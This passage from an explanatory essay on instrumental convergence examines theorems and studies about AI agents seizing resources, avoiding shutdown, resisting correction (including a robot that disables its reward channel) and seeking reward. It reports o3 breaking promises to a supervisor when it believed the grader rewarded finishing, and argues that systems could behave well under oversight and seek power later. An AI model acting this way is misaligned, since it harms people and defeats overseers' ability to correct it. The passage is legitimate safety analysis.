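The last row of the table supports him up to a point, but a large weight only stops the agent from stripping *h*. If the residents like 0101, they have no reason to welcome 1111. The designers would need to reward the right pattern. For instance, if 0101 were worth 10 to the agent and every other state of *h* were worth 0, the agent would leave *h* alone, because it could gain only 2 by taking from *h*. The disagreement is therefore about how hard it would be to write such a utility function for real people, and Thorstad is right that the theorems provide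 no evidence about that.

### Trade and seizure

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer several writers who expect powerful machines to be peaceful. One of them, the physicist Frank Tipler, argues that resources are so abundant that such machines would leave humanity alone. They reply that an agent could take resources both from space and from the Earth, so anyone who claims it would spare the Earth has to show that it would lose more than it gained by taking the Earth's resources. They estimate that a square metre of land receives around 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and that its plants and other biomass hold around 10⁸ joules of chemical energy. The biomass therefore holds only about as much energy as ten days of sunlight, and a patient agent would gain more from the land itself.

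This reply works only if the agent has resources to spare. If all its machines are busy in richer regions, a cheap lunch on Earth isn't compatible with its plan, and the theorems don't apply. But an agent that can build more machines may have spare ones later, so being busy elsewhere might only delay the problem.

Other writers argue that trade and cooperation are convergent goals too. Benson-Tilsen and Soares agree that an agent will trade, but only while trade brings in more than force would. They think it is reasonable to expect trade from a machine that isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole. If a machine could gain far more by rearranging the region humans occupy, and people couldn't stop it, it would do so unless its utility function gave it a reason not to.

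The comparison also depends on timing. Suppose trade brings the agent three units in each period, while seizure brings ten units in the first period and nothing afterwards. Over five periods trade is better, with 15 units against 10, but over three periods seizure is better, with 10 against 9. If the agent can also double its stock between periods, early resources are worth much more, and over five periods seizure gives 160 units against 93 from trade. Trade would be better again if the agent lost more than about four of its ten seized units to resistance. The model can include resistance only as a predictable response of the region, because it doesn't represent other agents as planners with their own strategies.

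### Costs, deadlines and modest goals

In the model, additional resources can never hurt, because at worst the agent leaves them unused. But real resources may need storage and guarding, and getting them may use up other resources. In the Bit Universe, suppose the agent doesn't care about *h* but has to spend two units of energy before it can act there. It starts with none, so it has to burn two bits in *g* first. Energy from *h* then lets it set the two remaining bits, but it could have set two bits without going. If it has to spend three units, going makes it worse off. An agent that started with three units to spare would still go.

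The model also has no deadline, since the agent decides when to halt. A deadline would matter because the agent can change only one bit per region in each step and needs energy first. With three steps, it can set at most two bits in *g*, and *g* can supply the energy for that, so it loses nothing by leaving *h* alone. With five steps, it can set all four bits, but only by taking from *h*. Deadlines limit turnpike theorems in a similar way. Faulwasser and Grüne point out that a bound on time spent away from the turnpike becomes trivial if plans can't exceed some fixed length. But a short deadline can also make seizure more attractive, as the trade example shows.

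Other limits come from how the model represents goals and knowledge. Utility depends only on final states, so the agent can't count theft against an outcome unless the theft itself leaves a trace in some region's final state. Utility is also a sum over regions, which rules out goals such as keeping region *g* no richer than region *h*. The agent knows exactly what every action will do, so acquiring resources is never a gamble. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the model can't predict when an agent with weaker reasoning would find these strategies. They also say that it handles self-preservation only crudely, for instance by adding a state of the world in which the agent can no longer take any action that has an effect.

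Goals that are easy to satisfy weaken the pressure further. If the agent wants only two 1s in *g*, it can get them without *h*, and Theorem 2 no longer applies. Theorem 1 still does, so burning *h* remains one of its optimal strategies. But the agent neither gains nor loses by taking from *h*, so even a slight preference for leaving *h* alone would stop it from doing so. A less predictable world could restore the pressure, as it did for Bostrom's agent that kept checking its 32 paperclips.

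Thorstad suggests bounded utility and risk aversion as possible safeguards. Both can work in the doubling example, but only under some conditions. An agent satisfied with four units stops investing after two periods, while one satisfied with a thousand behaves like an agent with no limit, since it can never get more than 16. Risk aversion stops the agent from investing at *p* = 0.6 but not at *p* = 0.9. Benson-Tilsen and Soares warn that an agent that accepts any plan above a certain level of utility might accept a plan to build a second, powerful agent that pursues the goal without restraint.

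## Does the pressure hold for agents that cannot find the best plan?

The pressure often holds. An agent that chooses carelessly still tends to take the branch with more outcomes, as long as it knows how to reach them and its goal favors some over others. But a short-sighted agent has no reason to acquire a resource if it can't see what the resource is good for. An agent that knows its plans may fail, however, has a reason to collect flexible resources that a perfect planner could do without.

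### One outcome on the left, nine on the right

Suppose an agent must go either left, where there is one final outcome, or right, where it can choose among nine. Its utility for each of the ten outcomes is drawn independently at random from between 0 and 1. A maximiser picks the outcome with the highest utility. Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest utility, so the maximiser goes right 90% of the time.

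A satisficer settles for anything good enough. Turner and Tadepalli define it as an agent that picks at random, with equal chances, among all the options whose expected utility reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, about half of the ten outcomes usually qualify. No outcome is more likely than any other to qualify or to be the agent's pick, so the satisficer also goes right 90% of the time. (This leaves out the one case in a thousand where nothing qualifies.)

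The same symmetry applies to any rule that looks only at the utilities and not at which outcome they belong to:

| How the agent chooses | Chance of going right |
|---|---|
| Highest utility | 90% |
| Lowest utility | 90% |
| At random among outcomes above a threshold | 90% |
| At random, but with better odds for higher utilities | 90% |
| Best of three outcomes drawn at random | 90% |
| At random, ignoring utility | 90% |
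| First outcome above 0.5, checking left first | 50% |
| First action on the list, which is left | 0% |

The last two rules break the symmetry because they depend on the order of the list. This matters for satisficers, since not everyone defines them the same way. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes a satisficer as an agent that takes the first action above its threshold. If such an agent checks left first, a lower threshold makes it more likely to go left. With a threshold of 0.1, it goes left 90% of the time. If it checks the options in random order, it goes right 90% of the time again.

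A quantiliser can also have a default. It starts from a base distribution over options, such as how often people choose each one, and draws at random from the top part of that distribution, ranked by expected utility. Turner and Tadepalli prove that quantilisers inherit the tendency if the base distribution is uniform. Suppose instead that the base distribution gives 91% to left and 1% to each outcome on the right. An agent then goes right 9% of the time if it draws from the top half of the distribution, 70% if it draws from the top 5%, and 90% if it draws from the top 1%. The more selective the agent is, the less effect a safe default has.

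An agent may also be unaware of some of its options. If a maximiser or a random satisficer knows how to reach the outcome on the left but only *k* of the nine on the right, it goes right with probability *k*/(*k* + 1). That is 75% if it knows three of the nine, and 50% if it knows one.

### What makes a rule retargetable

Turner and Tadepalli trace the shared tendency to a property they call retargetability. Let *A* be the smaller set of outcomes and *B* the larger one. The parameter θ is whatever setting steers the agent, such as its utility function, and *f*(*A* | θ) is the probability that the agent ends up in *A* under that setting. The rule is simply retargetable from *A* to *B* if a single permutation φ reverses every preference for *A*:

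if *f*(*A* | θ) > *f*(*B* | θ), then *f*(*A* | φ·θ) < *f*(*B* | φ·θ).

Here φ·θ is the setting after the permutation, for instance the utility function after two outcomes have swapped values. A rule is retargetable *n* times over if, for each orbit, one can choose *n* permutations that meet three conditions:

- Each of them turns every setting that favours *A* into one that favours *B*.
- The resulting settings are all ones the agent could have.
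- Two different permutations never produce the same setting, even from different starting points.

Every setting that favours *A* then has *n* partners of its own that favour *B*, so each orbit contains at least *n* times as many settings that favour *B* as favour *A* (theorem 3.6). The theorems for optimal agents use the same pairing argument, but here it does not assume that the agent is optimal.

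For example, the random satisficer favours left only if the outcome there is the only acceptable one. Swapping that outcome's utility with the utility of any of the nine outcomes on the right makes the right-hand outcome the only acceptable one, so at least nine times as many utility functions favour right as favour left. Turner and Tadepalli prove a similar result for every rule whose choices depend only on the options' expected utilities, provided that the options match in the way the earlier theorems require. The result covers maximising, minimising, random satisficing, picking the best of a random sample, and Boltzmann rationality, a standard model of noisy choice in which an option's probability is proportional to an exponential function of its expected utility. It doesn't cover an agent that always takes the same action, which they call "stubborn".

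These rules can produce the same majority in different ways. In the simplified Pac-Man example with utilities of 10, 5 and 0, a maximiser survives under four of the six assignments. A random satisficer with a threshold of 3 always survives under the two assignments that give death a 0. Under the other four, death and one fruit both meet the threshold, so it chooses death half the time. Averaged over the six assignments, both agents survive two thirds of the time, but the satisficer is never more likely to die than to survive under any single assignment.

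An agent that tends to choose the larger set may still have little reason to protect it. Suppose someone closes the road to the right in the example with ten outcomes. A maximiser is worse off 90% of the time. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.5 is worse off only about half the time, when the outcome on the left isn't good enough, and with a threshold of 0.1 only about a tenth of the time. The satisficer therefore has less reason to resist the closure. But if forcing the road open is one of several good enough plans, an agent that picks among them at random may still do it.

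Retargetability covers even rules with no goal. In one of Turner and Tadepalli's examples, Pac-Man's behaviour depends on a number from 1 to 6, and he dies only if it is 1, so five of the six settings keep him alive. If someone added six more settings that all lead to death, he would survive in only five of twelve. The theorem is therefore open to the same objection as the earlier ones, that the count depends on how one describes the alternatives.

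### A video game that some algorithms can't explore

Turner and Tadepalli apply the theory to *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari adventure game in which the player collects treasure and avoids traps. Rewards are rare, so the game is hard for algorithms that learn by trial and error. The player starts in a room with a ladder and has five actions: up, down, left, right and jump.

The result depends on whether the parameter determines what the agent wants to do or where it wants to end up. If an agent is rewarded only for its first action, most settings favour one of the four actions other than down, because there are more of them. But if every action except down would kill the player, an agent that cares about where it ends up would go down under most settings, because staying alive gives it more outcomes to choose from. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying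 than retargetability over final outcomes, but also less useful.

They then consider agents rewarded for what is on the screen after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible if the player leaves the first room, because the score, the items carried and the surroundings can all vary more. An agent that could always find the best screen would therefore leave the room under most reward functions.

Real learning algorithms may not get that far. Turner and Tadepalli consider rewards that give a fixed value to each of four kinds of item: keys, swords, torches and amulets. Deep Q-learning (DQN), an influential 2015 algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the first room, so no choice of item values can make it leave. Suppose instead that an algorithm can explore three more rooms and find a sword. If it stays in the first room, where the only item is a key, the key must have the higher value. Swapping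 the two values then makes it leave for the sword. An agent that could reliably bring back both items would leave whenever both have positive value.

Turner and Tadepalli expect more impressive algorithms to be more retargetable, and mention Go-Explore, which remembers how to return to places it has found. They conjecture that a planning method that gradually approaches optimal choice would show the tendency after a finite number of steps, before the agent has finished planning. In these examples, a lack of ability protects against the tendency only if it stops the agent from reaching the alternatives, not if it merely makes the agent choose badly among them.

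### Caring little about the future and not seeing it

In the comments on *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, Turner distinguishes two reasons an agent can be short-sighted. An agent with a low discount rate may know about a distant reward but give it little weight, while one with a short planning horizon may care a great deal about the distant future but be unable to work out how its actions will affect it.

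For example, a robot can choose between two ways of making paperclips:

- Work by hand, which produces one paperclip at step 1 and ends the job.
- Fetch wire at step 1, set up a machine at step 2 and make ten paperclips at step 3.

Suppose both methods could also produce staples or nails. A robot that wanted either of those would face the same choice, so the machine is useful for all three goals. What a robot does depends on its discount rate γ and on how far ahead it looks:

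| Discount rate | Steps the robot looks ahead | Value by hand | Value with machine | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.25 | Machine |
| 0.2 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.08 | By hand |
| 0.99 | 2 | 0.99 | 0 | By hand |
| 0.99 | 3 | 0.99 | 9.70 | Machine |

The robot in the third row cares almost as much about step 3 as about step 1, but it misses the benefit of the machine because it stops calculating one step too early. If someone gave it the wire, the ten paperclips would be only two steps away and it would set up the machine. A short-sighted agent may therefore use resources it happens to receive, even though it would never seek them out.

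Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of failure in language models in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*. They prove that for any return, however large, there is an environment where some plan achieves it but an agent that picks each step by an immediate score earns nothing. They also show that in some environments where such an agent earns nothing, looking one step ahead is enough to find the best plan.

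In their experiments, LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, answered questions by following links between facts. When the model chose each link by the link's immediate score, accuracy fell quickly as the questions required more links. Keeping several partial paths helped only a little, while simulating a few steps ahead slowed the decline. The first step mattered most. When the researchers forced a correct first step, all the methods did equally well, and when they forced one that looked good but led nowhere, all of them failed. The tasks didn't involve gathering resources, but fetching wire is a similar step, with no immediate reward but a large one later.

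Limited foresight can also weaken an agent's reason to survive. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) analyses agents that must survive on a limited budget. These agents may seek risk when their horizon is short, and become neutral toward risk or avoid it when their horizon is long. Suppose an agent can take a safe reward of 1 in each round, or a gamble that yields 3 half the time and otherwise ruins it for good. If it looks only one round ahead, it gambles, because the average reward of 1.5 is better than 1. If it looks ten rounds ahead, it starts with the safe option, because ruin would forfeit the rewards from all later rounds.

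Developers might try to weaken this pressure by limiting how far ahead an agent plans. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* discusses training that ignores outcomes beyond a limited time, but warns that a naive version could make agents less useful by leaving them unable to plan for the long term. The paper suggests having a trusted overseer reward good plans instead. Without a solution like this, developers who want more useful agents have a reason to drop the time limit.

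### Flexible resources as a hedge

The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy suggests a reason why an agent's limits could make power more attractive. In the same comments on *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, she describes a random network of states in which a powerful state is one with paths to most of the others. She claims that these connections would usually survive small changes to the network, because an agent that finds one path blocked can take another. Gaining power would then be safer than heading straight for a goal when the agent's model of the world may be wrong. Kosoy offers this idea without proof and leaves open which random networks would be realistic.

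An example shows how the hedge could work. An agent can either take a direct route to its goal, with no way to turn back if the route is blocked, or go first to a depot, where it can try three other routes one after another. The detour multiplies the value of reaching the goal by 0.9. Each route is open with the same probability, independently of the others.

| Chance that a route is open | Value of going directly | Value of going via the depot |
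|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.79 |

An agent with a perfect map goes straight to its goal, like the people who skip trade school because it would delay the career they want. An agent whose map is right 80% of the time does better to go to the depot first, whatever its goal, as long as several routes lead from the depot to that goal.

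But the agent has to know its map might be wrong. If it treats every route as certain, it goes directly and discovers the error too late. The routes also have to fail independently. If all three cross the same bridge, the depot offers no more protection than the direct route, and the agent still loses a tenth of the value by going there.

The hedge could also help an agent that can't plan far enough ahead. Turner agreed that gaining power is a "good heuristic" for an agent that can only plan within a few steps of its current state. Suppose the robot with a two-step horizon gives some value to the options still open after those two steps. It may then choose the machine, since a working machine can make three different products and finished handwork leaves no further options. However, designers, evolution or training would have to supply this rule of thumb, because it doesn't follow from having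 a short horizon.

### Faulty models also favour shorter plans

An unreliable model can also give an agent reason to invest less. Jiang and colleagues (2015) studied the loss from planning with an inaccurate model and then acting in the real environment. *POMRL* (2022) explains that the discount factor that minimises this loss can be lower than the one that reflects the agent's actual preferences, so an agent with little data can do better by planning as if the distant future mattered less. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) likewise describes experiments in which intermediate discount factors worked best, and the best factor rose as the model became more accurate.

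Recent work with learned models has found similar limits on how far ahead an agent should plan. *HaM-World* (2026) tested a planner on four control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart. A longer horizon lets the planner consider later consequences, but its prediction errors compound. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on every task. Planning 20 steps ahead instead of the usual six took over three times as long and lowered performance on three of the four tasks by between 8.8% and 85.8%.

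Whether a faulty model makes a resource more or less attractive therefore depends partly on how far away the resource is. In the depot example with routes that are open 80% of the time, suppose each step toward the depot reduces the remaining value by a tenth, through delay or risk of failure. A depot one step away is worth 0.89, compared with 0.80 for going directly. At two steps the depot is worth 0.804, which is still slightly better, but at three steps it is worth only 0.72. An agent with an unreliable model thus has more reason to seek general resources it can get and use soon, such as spare energy or money, than a factory that will be useful only if a long series of predictions comes true.

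There is also a limit to how bad a capable agent's model can be. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define a bounded agent by two numbers, a maximum goal depth *n* and a failure rate δ. For any goal that takes up to *n* subgoals in sequence, the agent succeeds with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. They prove that one can reconstruct a model of the environment from such an agent's choices. If an action leads to some next state with probability *P*, the model's error about *P* is at most

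√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For an even chance and a failure rate of 10%, the bound is 0.25 at a depth of 10 and 0.07 at a depth of 100. An agent that is reliably good at long tasks therefore can't be badly wrong about common events, so it has less need to hedge against them. It could still be wrong about rare events. If an event has a one-in-a-thousand chance, the bound at a depth of 100 is almost five in a thousand, which is larger than the probability itself, so a reserve against unlikely disasters could still be worthwhile. The theorem assumes that the agent can reach every state from every other, so it doesn't cover permanent shutdown.

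By contrast, Richens and colleagues show that an agent that optimises only the next step need not have learned any model of its environment. Such an agent would not see the depot, and an agent with a perfect map would usually have no use for it. The depot is therefore most useful as a hedge for an agent that can plan that far ahead but can't be sure of the routes to its goal. A perfect planner may still have other reasons to gather resources, such as using them to get more.

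### When more computation pays

Limited reasoning also gives agents a reason to want things that would be useless to an ideal reasoner. When thinking takes time and effort, computing power and stored results are useful for almost any goal. A faster processor wouldn't improve the plans of an agent that could already find the best plan instantly.

Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, works out when such resources are worth having for an agent with a limited budget of computational work. One of his examples is a chess program's endgame table, which stores results for positions with few pieces left so that the program need not work them out again. If a resource costs *C* to set up, saves Δ units of work per task and costs κ per task to maintain, it pays over *H* tasks only if

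*H*(Δ − κ) > *C*.

Suppose a table takes 100 units of work to build and 1 unit per game to maintain, and saves 5 units per game. It breaks even only after 25 games, so an agent that plans 20 games ahead won't build it. Resources that are seldom useful are even less worthwhile. One that saves a unit only on tasks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on saves 10 units over 1,000 tasks, so it is a net loss if maintaining it takes more than a hundredth of a unit per task. Sunehag also counts the work of deciding what to build, which is a heavier burden for an agent with little computing power.

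The same reasoning applies to protecting what the agent already has. By Sunehag's calculation, preventing a loss is worthwhile only if it takes less work than the probability of the loss multiplied by the work of recovering from it. If the agent has a 1% chance of losing the table before each game, and rebuilding it takes 100 units of work, guarding it is worth up to 1 unit per game. If a backup cuts the work of recovery to 10 units, guarding the table is worth only up to 0.1 units per game.

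## Which behaviour can training reach from a starting policy?

Training can reach the policies that lie along a path of improvements from the starting policy, and these may not include the best one. However useful a resource is, an agent learns to collect it only if it tries doing so at least occasionally during training and gets more reward when it does. This can keep an agent from ever pursuing convergent subgoals, but it can also lead an agent to pursue them for reasons that have little to do with its final goal.

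### A club the robot never finds

In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent acts and receives a reward, and an algorithm then makes actions more likely if they earned more than usual. Suppose someone trains the robot at the desk this way. In each episode, it can switch itself off for a reward of 0.6 or try to reach the club for a reward of 1. To reach the club, it must now leave the desk and then make two correct turns. Any mistake ends the episode with no reward.

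Going to the club is the best policy. Whether training finds it depends on how likely the robot is to take each right step to begin with:

| Chance of each right step | Chance of reaching the club in one episode | Average reward after leaving the desk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001% | 0.0001 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.01 |
| 80% | 51% | 0.64 |

If each right step has a 1% chance, a robot that kept this policy for 10,000 episodes would have about a 1% chance of ever seeing the club. Training lowers that chance further. When the robot leaves the desk, it nearly always earns 0 instead of 0.6, so the algorithm teaches it to stay, and there is no reward along the way to encourage leaving. With a 10% chance per step, the same fixed policy would see the club about ten times, but leaving the desk would still earn less on average than staying. In training, the robot might or might not learn the turns before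 it stops trying the corridor. With an 80% chance per step, leaving the desk earns more on average from the start.

Developers can change which behaviour training reaches without changing which policy is best. If entering the corridor earned the robot a reward of 0.7, it would learn to leave the desk and then have thousands of chances to learn the turns.

A useful definition of the policies that training can reach needs a training budget and a minimum probability. Requiring only a positive probability, as the definition of reachable states does, would include almost every policy, because most neural networks give every action at least a tiny probability and training could, with enough luck, lead almost anywhere. The definition could instead include, for example, the policies that 10,000 episodes produce at least one time in twenty. The states that training opens up are then those that at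 least one of these policies visits. If the robot has a 1% chance of taking each right step, the club is in its reachable set but not among the states that training opens up.

The result of training a language model also depends on its starting point. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation for how RL changes the probability of a trajectory (a whole sequence of steps), and one factor is the trajectory's current probability. If the rewards favour two trajectories equally but one starts out a thousand times as likely, its probability grows a thousand times as much. A blog post, *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, calls such effects "rich-get-richer dynamics". The post is about what a model learns from training, mostly on text, before heavy RL begins.

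### Ngo's objection to optimal policies

The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised this point with Turner in an online exchange. Ngo accepted that training on a random reward function would probably give convergent instrumental goals to a highly intelligent agent that could already make long-term plans but had no goals yet. But he thought a neural network with random initial settings would more likely get stuck early and never form anything like a goal. People also choose the rewards at every stage between such a network and a highly intelligent agent. Ngo therefore thought it plausible that they could develop agents that were intelligent in many ways but lacked whatever large-scale ambition requires.

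Turner agreed that the path through policy space matters, but Ngo went further and called it misguided to think about optimal policies at all. Ngo suggested that the optimal policy for human reproduction would be a brain that knew an enormous amount at birth, which doesn't help predict what people do. Turner replied that developers often use algorithms proven to eventually reach the optimal policy. He conceded that the proofs cover only algorithms that store a separate entry for each state, which nobody uses for serious tasks. But he argued that anyone who expects a design to be safe on realistic training paths but not at the optimum should have a strong explanation.

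Turner also had an argument that didn't assume an optimal agent. He could predict that Garry Kasparov wouldn't let him win a chess game in two moves, even though he couldn't predict Kasparov's opening. Similarly, given a randomly chosen goal, people can usually think of a better way to pursue it than dying, so a very capable agent should be able to as well. This is convincing for an agent that plans toward a goal, but Ngo doubted, in part, whether training produces such an agent. Ngo suggested that neural networks might be good at learning to follow rules and bad at learning to pursue outcomes. They could then earn high rewards on almost any task without developing convergent subgoals.

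Turner later added a note to the exchange saying Ngo had been right and that ignoring him had been a serious error. He still thinks the theorems are interesting, but as results about a utility function that is inside an agent and defined over the concepts it plans with. On this view, the theorems apply only once training has produced an agent with goals, and which goals it has is a separate question.

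### Goals that fit the training record

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to connect the theorems to training. They assume that training gives the agent a goal, represented by a reward function that may differ from the one its developers used. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the agent's actions in the states it visited during training are optimal.

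During training in the video game CoinRun, an agent got a reward for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. Its behaviour fit both a goal of reaching the coin and a goal of reaching the end. When researchers later moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then put a trained agent in a state it has never seen, where one action shuts it down. Their argument has four steps:

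1. The agent never visited the new states in training, so rearranging their rewards gives another goal that fits the training record.
2. The agent receives the reward for being shut down only once, but it can collect the reward of a recurrent state, one it can keep returning to, again and again. If the discount rate is high enough, shutdown can be optimal only if its reward is larger than that of every such state.
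3. Swapping the shutdown reward with the reward of any of these states therefore makes staying on better.
4. With *n* recurrent states to swap with, each goal that favours shutdown has *n* partners of its own that favour staying on. Among the goals that favour one or the other, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) favour staying on.

For example, suppose the agent can shut down or settle in one of three states, and γ is 0.9, so a reward it collects at every step forever is worth ten times as much as one it collects once. If shutdown gives a one-time reward of 50 and the three states give 4, 2 and 1 per step, shutdown is best, because it is worth 50 and the best state is worth 40. Swapping the 50 with any of the other three numbers makes staying on worth 500. The original goal and the three swapped versions fit the training record equally well, and three of the four favour staying on. This is Turner and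 Tadepalli's retargetability argument, applied only to goals that training does not rule out.

The final assumption is that training is equally likely to pick any of the compatible goals. Krakovna and Kramar conclude that the trained agent will probably avoid shutdown. They list this final assumption among several simplifying ones that they would like later work to examine.

Their assumption that rewards are never negative matters a great deal. In the example with three states, if all the rewards are independent uniform draws between 0 and 1, shutdown is best for one goal in 4,000. Subtracting 1 from every reward leaves the agent's ranking of the states unchanged, but shutdown is now best for 86% of goals, because the agent receives one negative reward instead of an endless series of them. This can't happen in Turner and colleagues' model, where an agent that is shut down keeps receiving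 the reward for that state.

The claim that any rewards for new states would fit the training record holds only if the agent also couldn't reach those states during training. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent can't return from the new situation to a training state, but not that it couldn't get from a training state to the new situation. If the agent could have walked into the new room during training and never did, its behaviour doesn't fit a goal that gives the room an enormous reward, because going there would have been better. This excludes some goals that favour staying on and some that favour shutdown, so the swaps may no longer pair up the goals that remain.

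The least plausible assumption is that a compatible goal is chosen at random, and CoinRun is evidence against it. A random goal would give arbitrary rewards to the states in the altered levels, so an agent with such a goal would have no particular reason to run to the end. The real agent did run to the end, continuing a simple pattern that had worked before. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a blog post, includes this in its account of training, which it compares to Bayesian updating. In that account, how likely a pattern of thought is after training depends on how well training selects for it and how likely it was beforehand.

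An agent can still have a reason to avoid shutdown without the random choice. Whether it has learned to want the coin or the end of the level, it has a reason to stay on until it gets there. The reason therefore depends on whether the simple goals that training tends to produce require the agent to keep acting, which counting the compatible goals can't establish.

### How far can an overseer still move the agent?

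An unwanted goal does less harm if people can still train it away. In 2021 Turner proposed a measure of how far they can, which he called policy-modification corrigibility. ("Corrigibility" usually means an AI system's willingness to let people correct it.) It has the same form as empowerment, but it treats the overseer's policy as the message and the agent's later policy as the signal received:

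corrigibility = maximum of *I*(overseer's policy now; agent's policy at time *n*), given the current state and the agent's current policy.

Here *I* is mutual information. If the overseer can steer the agent to any one of four policies by time *n*, the agent's corrigibility is 2 bits. If the agent will follow the same policy whatever the overseer does, its corrigibility is 0. If the overseer can choose between two policies but gets the wrong one 10% of the time, the agent's corrigibility is about 0.53 bits.

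Suppose the robot's developers can reward it for going to either the club or the library, and want it to go to whichever one they reward. If the robot almost never leaves the desk, both choices lead to the same policy, and its corrigibility is close to 0. An overseer who can also reward it for entering the corridor may be able to teach it to go to either destination, which would make its corrigibility 1 bit. A second robot might score 0 because it has disabled the channel through which its developers send rewards. The measure doesn't distinguish resistance from an inability to learn, though an overseer would have to handle them very differently.

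The score also depends on the time limit. An agent that resists change for a week and then accepts it scores 0 if *n* is three days away, but may score highly if *n* is a month away. Like empowerment, the measure also counts options that nobody wants. An overseer who could set a robot to hum any of 1,024 tunes would have 10 bits, even if no amount of training could stop the robot from locking the door. A fairer test of control would be whether the overseer can get from the agent's present policy to a safe one. This requires deciding which policies are safe, much as a penalty for side effects requires choosing a baseline.

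### What o3 learned about its grader

Training can't remove a goal that never lowers the agent's reward. Ngo's later paper, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), argues that goals that motivate power-seeking could persist this way. A system with such a goal would behave well as long as it expected its supervisors to penalise misbehaviour. Its good behaviour would earn high rewards, which would reinforce the goal behind it. The system might seek power openly only after training ended.

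The argument requires a system that behaves well because it expects to be rewarded for it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for a tendency of this kind in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it has some notion of its grader (the automated process that scores its outputs) and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. When the grader rewards what the developers intend, a reward-seeker behaves just like a model that cares about the developers' intentions.

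To separate the two, the researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents describe a grader that rewards finishing tasks and a leadership at OpenAI that values honesty. The other copy's documents swap these preferences. If each copy then does what it believes the grader rewards, the model is reward-seeking. The documents never describe how AI models behave, so the copies can't be imitating behaviour they read about there.

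An earlier version of the method failed because it changed a model's beliefs about only one party. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. After learning from the documents that European Union law required a certain coding style, the model reasoned that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style. The new version prevents this by setting two parties against each other. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each of three test models had learned to please.

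Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different stages of one RL run that included no safety training. In one task, the model has made a promise to a supervisor and can finish the job only by breaking it. The table gives the share of cases in which it broke the promise:

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
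|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The change of belief roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise early in training and multiplied them by almost 70 later. The late version was also more honest than the early one when it believed that honesty would be rewarded. So the additional training made o3's honesty depend much more on what it thought the grader would reward, rather than simply making it less honest.

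Both early copies broke the promise far less often than the early model had before reading the documents, so the documents may have had side effects. The researchers suspect that so much material about honesty primed the models to consider it. But they found a similar trend on questions of coding style, where no answer is better than another. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions of o3 favoured the grader's preference more strongly, while their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader stayed about the same.

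The result may not hold for every model. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. Olmo and o3 differ in too many ways to tell from this why the results differed.

A model can seek reward without seeking power. It may want the grader's approval for its own sake, or as a way to avoid modification and keep its options open. Only the second is an instance of instrumental convergence. Højmark and colleagues' definition deliberately covers both, because both lead the model to do what it thinks the grader rewards. Their experiments show that training can make a model much more sensitive to its grader, which Ngo's argument depends on, but they don't show that the model is protecting a further goal.

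### Why varied training favours general strategies

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues try to explain why some traits become more common during training. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less frequent, and they tested it on several models and training set-ups. It predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

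A simple calculation shows how variety could have this effect. Suppose an agent trains for 1,000 episodes, divided equally among several environments. In each environment it can use a local trick that works only there or a general strategy that works everywhere. At the start, each local trick has 10,000 times the weight of the general strategy. Each episode in which a strategy could work increases its weight by 1%, so a local trick gains weight only in its own environment, while the general strategy gains weight in all of them.

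| Number of environments | After training, in any one environment |
|---|---|
| 1 | Local trick ahead, 10,000 to 1 |
| 2 | Local trick ahead, 69 to 1 |
| 10 | Local trick ahead, 1.3 to 1 |
| 100 | General strategy ahead, 1.9 to 1 |

The amount of training is the same in every row. *Physics of RL*, a blog post with a more detailed toy model, likewise finds that sufficiently varied training can make reward-seeking dominate even when it is unlikely at the start. The variety needed rises as the starting probability falls, and the boundary between where reward-seeking dominates and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line when both are plotted on logarithmic scales.

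Training can instil a convergent subgoal even if the agent does no planning, as in Arbital's example of the system that learned to seek computing power. Training in varied environments should strengthen such a habit if, in many of them, the agent can collect spare money, tools or access and use them to get more reward. If every task comes with exactly the tools it requires, collecting more never helps, and an agent could become very capable without picking up the habit.

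### Power-seeking that serves no goal

An agent that learned to gather power as a habit might do so even where power is useless to it. Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, argues that such tendencies can come from RL or from "persona selection", in which a model comes to act out one of the characters it learned about from text. The usual scenarios assume that an AI system seeks power because this serves its goals and has a plausible chance of success. Taylor thinks a model could instead act dangerously as part of a plan that was bound to fail.

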